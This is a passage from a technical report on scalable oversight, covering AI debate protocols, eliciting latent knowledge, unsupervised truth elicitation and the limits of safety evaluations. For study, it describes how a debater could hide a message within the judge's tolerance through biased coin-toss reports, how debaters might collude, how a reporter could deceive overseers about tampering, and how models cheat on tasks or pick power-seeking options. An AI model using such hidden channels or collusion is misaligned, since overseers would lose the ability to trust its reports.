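This matters when the number in the earlier example really is prime. A dishonest Bob could still answer, as before, that the number isn't prime and that one range contains a factor, but that he can't say which. Each of his 90% ratings is off by only ten percentage points, so an honest Alice can gain only 0.1 from whichever subclaim she picks, and Bob can spread the remaining doubt over ten smaller ranges in the next round. Because Bob's answers are the same whether or not the number is prime, the protocol can't reward Alice much in one case without risking a reward for her in the other. With $\rho$ set low enough to be useful, the protocol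 rejects both arguments. Raising the stakes tenfold each round would protect the honest Alice in theory, but the difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty would then be no larger than if Bob had guessed.

If an argument is unstable, Bob can still beat a false claim, but Alice may be unable to win with a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They suggest that conclusions drawn from many pieces of uncertain evidence will often be stable and that mathematical proofs often won't be. A developer could require proofs to be in Lean and use debate for other arguments. This would still leave out much useful reasoning, such as a legal or engineering argument that depends on every step being correct.

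### What the guarantee covers

With $d$ rounds of subdivision, an honest Alice can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob, provided that she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. The other half of the theorem says that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most

$$\frac{\text{share of her answers that are right}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

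where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power.

A developer could use this to check a superhuman model without an answer key. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 2$, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64. If Alice is right on only half the questions, a good enough Bob will limit her to about half that amount, so low earnings are a warning. High earnings are reassuring only if Bob is good enough. Even then, they are evidence only about Alice's answers as a whole, because the judge's verdict in any single debate can still be wrong.

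Bob's computing needs also limit how many subclaims Alice can divide an argument into at once. He has to give a probability for every combination of subclaims, and the theorem's bound on his computing contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The drug example, with 12 studies, would be impractical on this bound, so Alice would have to group the studies and divide each group later.

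The theorem shows that a good estimator, Bob, exists and isn't much larger than Alice, but it doesn't show how to find him. The proof builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities towards the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator.

The requirement on Alice's knowledge is also necessary. In a comment on the protocol, Irving points out that without this requirement, people could restate a problem algebraically so that it had plenty of independent evidence and therefore looked stable. But Alice might not know any of the answers that make up this evidence.

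An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

### Learning from verdicts alone

Most theory about debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. Lechner and colleagues instead assume that the debaters know only a range of ways the judge might rule. The debaters' only feedback is the verdict at the end of each debate, and they never see the true answer.

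This makes losing hard to interpret. A proposer who defends the right answer with a bad argument can lose in the same way as one who defends the wrong answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, but two cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating responder raises objections to learn from the verdict rather than to win. These cases show that a contest can be a poor way to teach the right strategy even when that strategy wins. They don't show that cooperation is better in general, and a developer who trained two models to cooperate would lose the pressure on each to expose the other.

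Lechner and colleagues also studied judges who sometimes get it wrong. In ordinary online learning, where a model makes a prediction and then sees a label, the best learners' error rate approaches 1% if 1% of the labels are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debate problems, wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. If the best learner would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. With $d = 10$, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could cause an error rate of around 10%, up to a constant factor. This is a worst case, and nobody has measured how sensitive real debate training is to wrong verdicts.

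### Winning honestly while pursuing another goal

Even if the judge is always right, a debater can usually win with any of several true arguments, and it may choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose a model argues, correctly, that a bridge design is safe. It could win by citing load tests or by comparing the design with a rival firm's bridge that cracked. The comparison could also turn the judge against the rival firm, even though the question was only whether the design is safe.

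*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) measures how much a debater can communicate in this way. It uses a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater reports the probability of each step of a random computation, and the other can challenge any report. The judge upholds a challenge only if the report is off by more than a set tolerance. For a computation whose output isn't very sensitive to small errors, the published formula gives a tolerance of about 1/600.

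A debater can use this tolerance to send a message. Suppose the computation includes a million fair coin tosses. The debater can report a 50.1% chance of heads at every toss to mean "yes", or 49.9% to mean "no". Each report is within the tolerance, so a challenge would fail. But the protocol uses the reported probabilities to generate the tosses, so the record will contain about 501,000 heads for "yes" and 499,000 for "no". Random variation is only about 500 heads, so anyone who knows what to count can read the message. As Holland and colleagues put it, the information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when each round reveals very little.

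Their remedy is to let the challenger test for errors that persist in the same direction over many rounds, which takes more of the judge's time. This narrows the channel they studied but leaves others open. For example, a debater could still choose the argument about the cracked bridge, because it contains no error.

### What experiments with debate have found

The best-known experiments use judges who lack information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions from QuALITY, the collection of questions about long stories. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Without a debate, human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%, where guessing would give 50%. With a debate, the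 figures rose to 88% and 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because training would tend to make debaters more persuasive.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

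But a superhuman model may have a skill that the judge lacks, not just a text that the judge hasn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than a single adviser assigned to argue for a random answer. It reliably did better than the judge working alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and the results on other tasks were mixed.

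A newer study had people and models judge the same debates. According to El Cronista's *Investigación de la UBA*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires took 100 questions from ten scientific and technical fields. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question over three rounds, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one. Across five experiments, the accuracy of the 507 human judges rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Model judges generally didn't improve, and some got worse.

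The human result is less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests. With two options, guessing would give 50%, and the participants started below that, presumably because the questions invited a common mistake. A debate that only made people doubt their first answer could have moved them much of the way to 50%, and they finished less than eight points above it. The result for model judges matters in practice because developers who want to train on millions of debates will need models to judge most of them.

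*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes evaluating a protocol by how much better a model scores when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood, rather than by the judge's accuracy. This measure is closer to what matters in training, because a fairly accurate judge could still give a model little reason to be honest. The benchmark comes with software for comparing protocols and a demonstration on debate.

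In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight fares as the gap in ability widens. They had models of different strengths play four games, with one side standing for the overseer and the other for the system it was trying to control. They measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if developers used a chain of overseers, each supervising a stronger one. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a back door hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. General ability seems to matter less in debate than in the other games, perhaps because the truth is easier to defend. Even with debate, oversight would fail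 almost half the time, and success rates fall further as the gap grows.

Recursive self-critiquing uses no opponent. One person or model answers a question, a second criticises the answer, a third criticises the criticism, and so on. Xueru Wen and colleagues propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) that each layer is easier to judge than the one before it. They tested this with people and models and call the results promising. However, a critic gains nothing by refuting the previous one, so a mistake that sounds right to everyone may go unnoticed at every layer.

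All of these experiments used known answers to score the results, and often also to decide which side was arguing for the truth. Irving thinks that experiments since the early work have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wants new question sets designed to provoke them. The story questions leave little room for such arguments, because a short quotation can often settle the dispute.

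### Can a weaker judge rely on the contest?

In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had prepared and stood to win £1,000. Most of the advantage seems to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

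These experiments show why a judge shouldn't hear only one side, but they didn't test debate as a form of oversight, because the persuader faced no equally capable opponent. They also suggest that strict length limits might help, since a judge faced with a large number of claims may reward quantity.

Irving discussed the wider problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to control superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange, in which Yudkowsky says he expects aligning such systems to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

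In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as one. This objection applies directly to debate, because two debaters might stage a dispute over a harmless detail, convince the judge that one of them had clearly won, and never mention the serious flaw.

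The case for debate is that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so a debater that cares only about its score does worse if it hides its opponent's mistake. But Irving and his co-authors describe their protocol as one component of a safety case that still has many holes, including debaters that hide information in their subclaims and systematic errors by human judges.

Yudkowsky's objection concerns models that have goals other than scoring points, and the theorems don't identify which models these are. Holland and colleagues show that such a model could serve another goal without losing a single debate. To test for outright collusion, researchers could plant a flaw that both debaters are known to be able to find and see whether either points it out. But two models that can coordinate in secret might also recognise the planted flaw as a test.

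## Answers that agree with each other and are all wrong

Two debaters who believe the same falsehood have no reason to dispute it. Similarly, consistency checks can't detect a coherent error, which is a set of wrong answers that agree with each other.

Suppose an examiner takes 20 historical events and asks a model which came first in each of the 190 possible pairs. There are $2^{190}$ possible sets of answers. A set is free of contradictions only if it puts the events in a single order, which leaves $20!$, or about 2.4 quintillion, sets. Checking for consistency therefore rules out nearly all the possible sets, but only one of those left is correct. A model that put all 20 events in reverse order would get all 190 comparisons wrong without contradicting itself.

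### A model that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training could produce coherent errors. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera.

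To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly.

A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool a person. If the diamond has been stolen but the video shows it in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

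The human simulator's wrong answers agree with each other because a well-deceived person's beliefs do. If asked, it says that the diamond is there, that nobody entered the vault and that the camera works. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, training may even favour the human simulator, because it matches their labels better than an honest reporter does. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that many other reporters could also correctly answer every question people can check, so ruling out the human simulator wouldn't be enough.

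### Attempts to tell the two reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed training method by looking for a plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject the method if they find even one, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method can fail, but don't show that it is likely to.

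Some proposals try to get correct labels for cases that would fool an observer. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the case truthfully. If the operator exploits one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, observers probably won't think of that flaw, so a reporter that copies their judgments will get the case wrong. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would do perfectly in training and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

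AI assistants could try to teach people that physics, but turning everything the predictor has learned into explanations people can follow might take far more computing than training the predictor did. A more speculative method would search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. The picture that predicts best might not include diamonds or robbers, and then nobody could use it to tell whether the diamond is safe.

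Other proposals keep the ordinary labels and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| Penalise a reporter that… | Why this might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter could escape |
|---|---|---|
| is complex | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is vast, translating its state may be even more complex |
| uses a lot of computing | An honest reporter can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating human reasoning may be cheap on the training cases |
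| reads results that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out the video last, after the facts behind it | The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what happened |
| works with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, while a translator depends on the predictor's details | It can check which predictor it has and talk nonsense with any other |
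| gives inconsistent answers across cases | A human simulator judges each case separately | It can learn to look consistent |

The penalty for reading late results fails when what people will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose a robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out, and first rigs the camera to show it forever. From then on, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may or may not take it. A reporter trained to answer early could stop at that point and report that the diamond is safe, even if the robber later takes it.

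The penalty for inconsistency is the closest to the methods in this report. An examiner could compare two nearly identical cases, one with obvious tampering and one with invisible tampering, and catch a reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case. But a reporter trained against such comparisons has to satisfy only the checks that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter can always satisfy them, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people also choose between consistent theories by preferring simple ones that have worked before.

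In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several proposals started from the fact that a human simulator gives the same answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, because both produce the same video. A developer could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among false stories that fit the video.

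Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a screen goes up in front of the camera a little faster each time. A human simulator reports a theft until the screen goes up between two frames, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe. The proposal requires the predictor's internal state to change smoothly with the world, which it might not do. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would change its state only slightly but correspond to a large change in the world.

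None of this shows that the problem is unsolvable. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a method could work even in the worst case.

### Searching for truth inside a model

The human simulator learns from human labels, so some researchers have tried to do without them by training on consistency itself. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for the truth in a model's internal activity. They ended each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activity in both cases. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to turn the two recordings into a probability $p^+$ that "Yes" is the true answer and a probability $p^-$ that "No" is. Training makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

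$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the negation check from forecasting. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 50% for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero when the probe assigns 100% to one answer and 0% to the other.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that, on ten varied collections of questions, CCS did better than simply asking the model. But in 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects any other property a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a river. If the probe returns $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions that mention a river, and the reverse for all others, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, as they would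 be for a perfect truth detector.

A probe that reports the opposite of the truth also has zero loss, so anyone who uses CCS needs an anchor to determine whether their probe reports the truth or its opposite.

The proof doesn't show that training would ever find the river probe, because a probe can use only properties that the model's activity represents in a suitable form. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added irrelevant words or an imaginary character's opinion to the prompts, and found that CCS could end up tracking the words or the opinion instead of the right answer.

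### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a more demanding kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples as true or false, so that each label is easy to predict from all the others. The method looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

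$P$ is the probability that a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text, assigns to the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$, given the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

For example, suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled true, so there are four possible labellings. A model given the honesty claim labelled true will give a high probability to the code claim being true as well, so labelling both true gets a high score.

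Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, resolving conflicts as it goes. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models, models trained on supplied labels, and CCS probes.

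| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The supplied labels were correct, except in the third row, where each came from a single human annotator. The last row is the closest to a superhuman task, because people got only 60% of the pairs right. ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have obscured.

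Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels. On average it scored as well as a version trained on Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so they show agreement with that model's standards but don't establish that the assistant's answers were correct.

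ICM can bring out only ideas the pretrained model already associates with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a developer who likes poems about the sun and asks which of two poems is better. ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem the developer would prefer. The model presumably applied some other idea of a good poem consistently.

Another experiment suggests that ICM's mistakes are coherent. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with the errors scattered at random, and models learned less from it. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task better. This helps when the model mostly understands the task correctly, but if it didn't, nothing in the labels would stand out as wrong.

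### Conditions that these methods handle badly

Canavan and colleagues argue that most tests of such methods are too easy. In the usual datasets, truth is the most prominent feature for the model, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages and tested CCS, related probes and several prompting methods. They replaced ICM with a similarly accurate method that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly labels examples, using its own earlier labels as a guide.

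The model was told that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. This was meant to make something other than truth stand out, and it reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, adding extra punctuation to one solution reduced accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense reduced it by less than two, probably because these features are less prominent to the model.

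The methods failed more completely on political statements. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, every method except one kind of ensemble found a real and consistent pattern, but the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

Training examples that were mostly of one kind also caused trouble, and a developer who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless code to learn from. When 99% or 100% of the examples were harmless, no method that learned from them reached an AUC above 0.75 at ranking harmless commands above malicious ones. On maths problems, CCS did badly when every example was a correct solution, but as well as usual or better when every example was incorrect.

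The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political claims about what should be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims middling ones. For every method, the maths solutions accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores. A share of 50% would mean that the method was about as confident about politics as about maths.

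Canavan and colleagues tried two changes. They combined many probes, in case the most prominent pattern was wrong but another was right, and they trained a probe on the CCS loss together with correct labels for easy questions. Both changes helped in some cases, and a combination of probes was the one exception on the political statements, but neither change was reliable.

These experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which answered without reasoning first, and some of the datasets are artificial. Newer models might do better. But a developer without an answer key would have seen only confident, consistent answers.

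### Training a model to agree with itself

Reinforcement learning can also use agreement as its reward. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. If the model is right 60% of the time on a question, training pushes it towards the right answer. If it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training pushes it towards that wrong answer. The model may eventually give the same answer every time on every question, and it will then get full reward whether those answers are right or wrong.

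A model can also reach perfect agreement with itself by answering "1" to every maths problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training at first improved mathematical accuracy about as quickly as training on correct answers. With longer training, the reward stayed high while accuracy collapsed, because the models had learned to give the same answer whatever the question.

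Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, expect such problems to grow as rewards depend less on independent evidence. They warn that models, the questions they generate and the systems that score them could adapt to each other while performance by any outside measure stagnates or declines.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on agreement works because the information comes from the pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal from human text. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set, and shows that ICM and several other methods search for sets with high coherence, or something close to it.

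Such a search can miss errors, as one of their examples also shows. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and gives each of four combinations without mayonnaise a 17.5% chance. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, but by the model's own estimate it is wrong 70% of the time. Looking for more coherence won't reveal what a particular person likes.

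### Errors that models share

An examiner can use a second model to catch one model's coherent errors if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a subject model and a judge model each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge will make the same mistake on only one in 30 of the questions that the subject gets wrong. But if the judge is wrong on half of those questions, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it will share 30% of the subject's errors.

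*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would explain:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. In the example it is about 81.3%, while the models with shared errors agree on 88% of questions, so $\kappa$ is about 0.36. The published measure also accounts for the models' confidence. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for differences in ability. They also found that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have improved.

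*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models, also reports that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Choosing a rival from another developer may therefore help less than expected, and the problem could be worst for the models that most need oversight.

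Copies of a single model are the extreme case. Qiu and colleagues show that if two copies keep rewriting opposing arguments in response to each other, with no judge, they are searching for a pair of arguments the model finds coherent. The exchange can bring out what the model already knows, but it adds no independent evidence.

### Is a false story harder to keep up than the truth?

Someone who invents one fact has to adjust every connected fact, and the number of possible connections grows quickly. A truthful model only has to report what it has already worked out. If examiners choose sets of questions at random, a dishonest model can't know which of its answers they will compare. Christiano and colleagues say that honesty could then be the way to pass that takes the least computation, and that training which penalises extra computation might favour it.

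They doubt that this is always so, because a human simulator answers every question from a deceived person's single picture of the world, so the thousandth answer need be no harder than the first. Looking consistent to people depends mostly on how people reason, which doesn't become more complicated as the predictor grows. Translating honestly from a very large predictor might therefore be harder than answering according to human beliefs. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

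The prize competition gives the reply some support. One group of proposals rewarded the reporter for giving answers that another AI system found useful. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people can't settle. When a proposal also required those answers to be consistent, the Alignment Research Center could defeat it only by making the further pessimistic assumption that the reporter could easily choose a coherent false world to carry the code. This is easy for some facts. For example, a reporter can give any answer about the far side of the Moon if none of its other answers depend on that answer.

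Some experiments also support this. When Wen and colleagues started ICM with nothing but wrong labels, accuracy on the misconception questions fell only moderately because the search gradually corrected the labels. The true labels apparently fit together more easily than the false ones. In cross-examinations by Cohen and colleagues, claims ChatGPT invented on request failed more often than its ordinary mistakes, and other false answers often supported the mistakes that survived.

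These results suggest that improvised falsehoods are hard to maintain and that sincere misconceptions may not be. The experiments by Canavan and colleagues fit this too, because the models sorted political statements by leaning more easily than by truth. The argument depends on how the difficulty of maintaining a false story grows with the number of questions, which none of these experiments measured.

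### What anchors can rule out

Anchors, which are comparisons with known answers, are very effective for the 20 historical events. If the model has the whole order backwards, a single anchor exposes the error. If the model's answers form a consistent order, an examiner can confirm all 190 answers by checking only the 19 pairs of neighbouring events. Small coherent errors are harder to find. If the model has swapped two neighbouring events but made no other error, only one comparison is wrong, and a randomly chosen anchor has a 1 in 190 chance of catching it.

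Qiu and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to describe a set of answers with the help of the pretrained model, so that more coherent answers have a smaller $L$. If the examiner knows the right answers to $N$ randomly chosen questions, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

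With $L = 100$, 10,000 known answers and 95% confidence, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. With $L = 1{,}000$, it could be as much as 32 points. Coherence therefore makes each known answer more informative. But the bound grows without limit as the number of known answers, $N$, falls towards zero, so coherence alone does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

The theorem also requires the questions with known answers to be a random sample of all questions, but an examiner of a superhuman model can usually answer only the easier ones. Canavan and colleagues tested whether answers to easy questions help with other questions by training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. With the larger Llama model, the probe separated malicious commands from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.87, better than any method that learned from the lopsided examples.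 With the smaller model, the AUC was only 0.67. On the political statements, the same kind of probe still tracked political leaning better than truth.

A human simulator would pass any number of anchors of this kind, because it is right whenever people are. To expose it, an examiner needs cases where an observer would be wrong but the examiner has another way to know the right answer. Staged deceptions provide some of these cases, since the operator of the vault knows where the diamond went. Forecasts provide others, because they can be checked later. A forecast that persuaded everyone in March can turn out to be wrong in November, however well it agrees with the model's other answers.

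## What it means when a search finds nothing

Suppose an examiner asks a model 10,000 questions, can reliably recognise a wrong answer, and finds none. This null result may mean that the model has no failures of the kind the examiner was looking for, or that the examiner didn't ask the questions that would reveal them. How strongly it supports the first explanation depends mostly on how the examiner chose the questions.

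### Random questions

The easiest case is an examiner who draws questions at random from those that users ask. If the model fails on a share $p$ of them, the chance of $n$ clean answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If the failure rate were any higher, the examiner would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about $3/n$.

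After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean trials. Developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

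The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to $3/(0.8n)$, or 375,000 failures in a billion uses.

The trials must also be independent, so asking 100 questions 100 times each doesn't count as 10,000 trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on every version of some question templates and found that a few of the values filled into the blanks caused a large share of the failures. If a model fails every time on certain questions and never on others, the examiner who repeated 100 questions has run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

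### Test questions that differ from real ones

The $3/n$ bound applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Test questions can differ considerably from real ones, even when an automated auditor tries to imitate real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard an auditor's transcripts were to distinguish from real ones. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. These additions didn't significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests.

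A mismatch matters most when a failure depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. Suppose the condition holds in one test question in 100,000 but in one real use in 100, and the model always fails when it holds. There is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 test questions meets the condition. The model would then pass the test but fail ten million times in a billion uses, over 30 times the bound. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that an examiner who sees only a model's answers cannot reliably estimate the risk from such models if the test is expected to meet the condition at most a handful of times.

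### Why a directed search gives no bound

An examiner who searches for failures will usually find more of them than one who samples at random. But if the search finds nothing, the examiner can't apply the $3/n$ rule, because the questions aren't a random sample of what users ask. Finding no failures in ten thousand variations on one question about drug doses is little evidence that the AI is reliable on chemistry, and perhaps not much evidence that it is reliable on drug doses in another language.

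Jones and colleagues point out that a directed search can mislead by finding failures too rare ever to come up in practice, or by missing common ones because it searches among the wrong kinds of question or gets stuck. A search that finds nothing may also be a poor guide to what the next one will find. For example, some defended versions of the Go program KataGo withstood the old attackers but lost to new ones.

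A list of failures found can also only make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model behaves well in $C$ cases and fails in $U$ others, and an audit finds a share $p$ of those failures. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares the apparent share of good behaviour with the true one:

$$\frac{C}{C + pU} \ge \frac{C}{C+U}.$$

If a model behaves well in 900 cases and fails in 100, and an audit finds 70 of the failures, the model appears to behave well 92.8% of the time instead of 90%. If later models fail more often and audits find a smaller share of the failures, the apparent rate of good behavior can stay flat while the true rate falls. A random sample doesn't have this bias, because it can err in either direction.

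### Extrapolating from the worst responses

A model may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and comply the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a question produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two questions that produced no failures in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the researchers use these differences to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet.

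Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $c$ and $k$. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The worst has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$), and the tenth-worst, which represents the worst in 100, has one in a million ($10^{-6}$). Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the next tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 2.67, the worst of 10,000 questions should produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts. For the worst of 100,000, the forecast is about once in 60. The researchers fitted the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test, not just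 two.

They tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. They report that the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average miss was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

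The researchers also had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They then forecast how likely it would be to choose a misaligned option, such as gaining power, on a multiple-choice question under the instructions that made that choice most likely. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned option the likelier choice.

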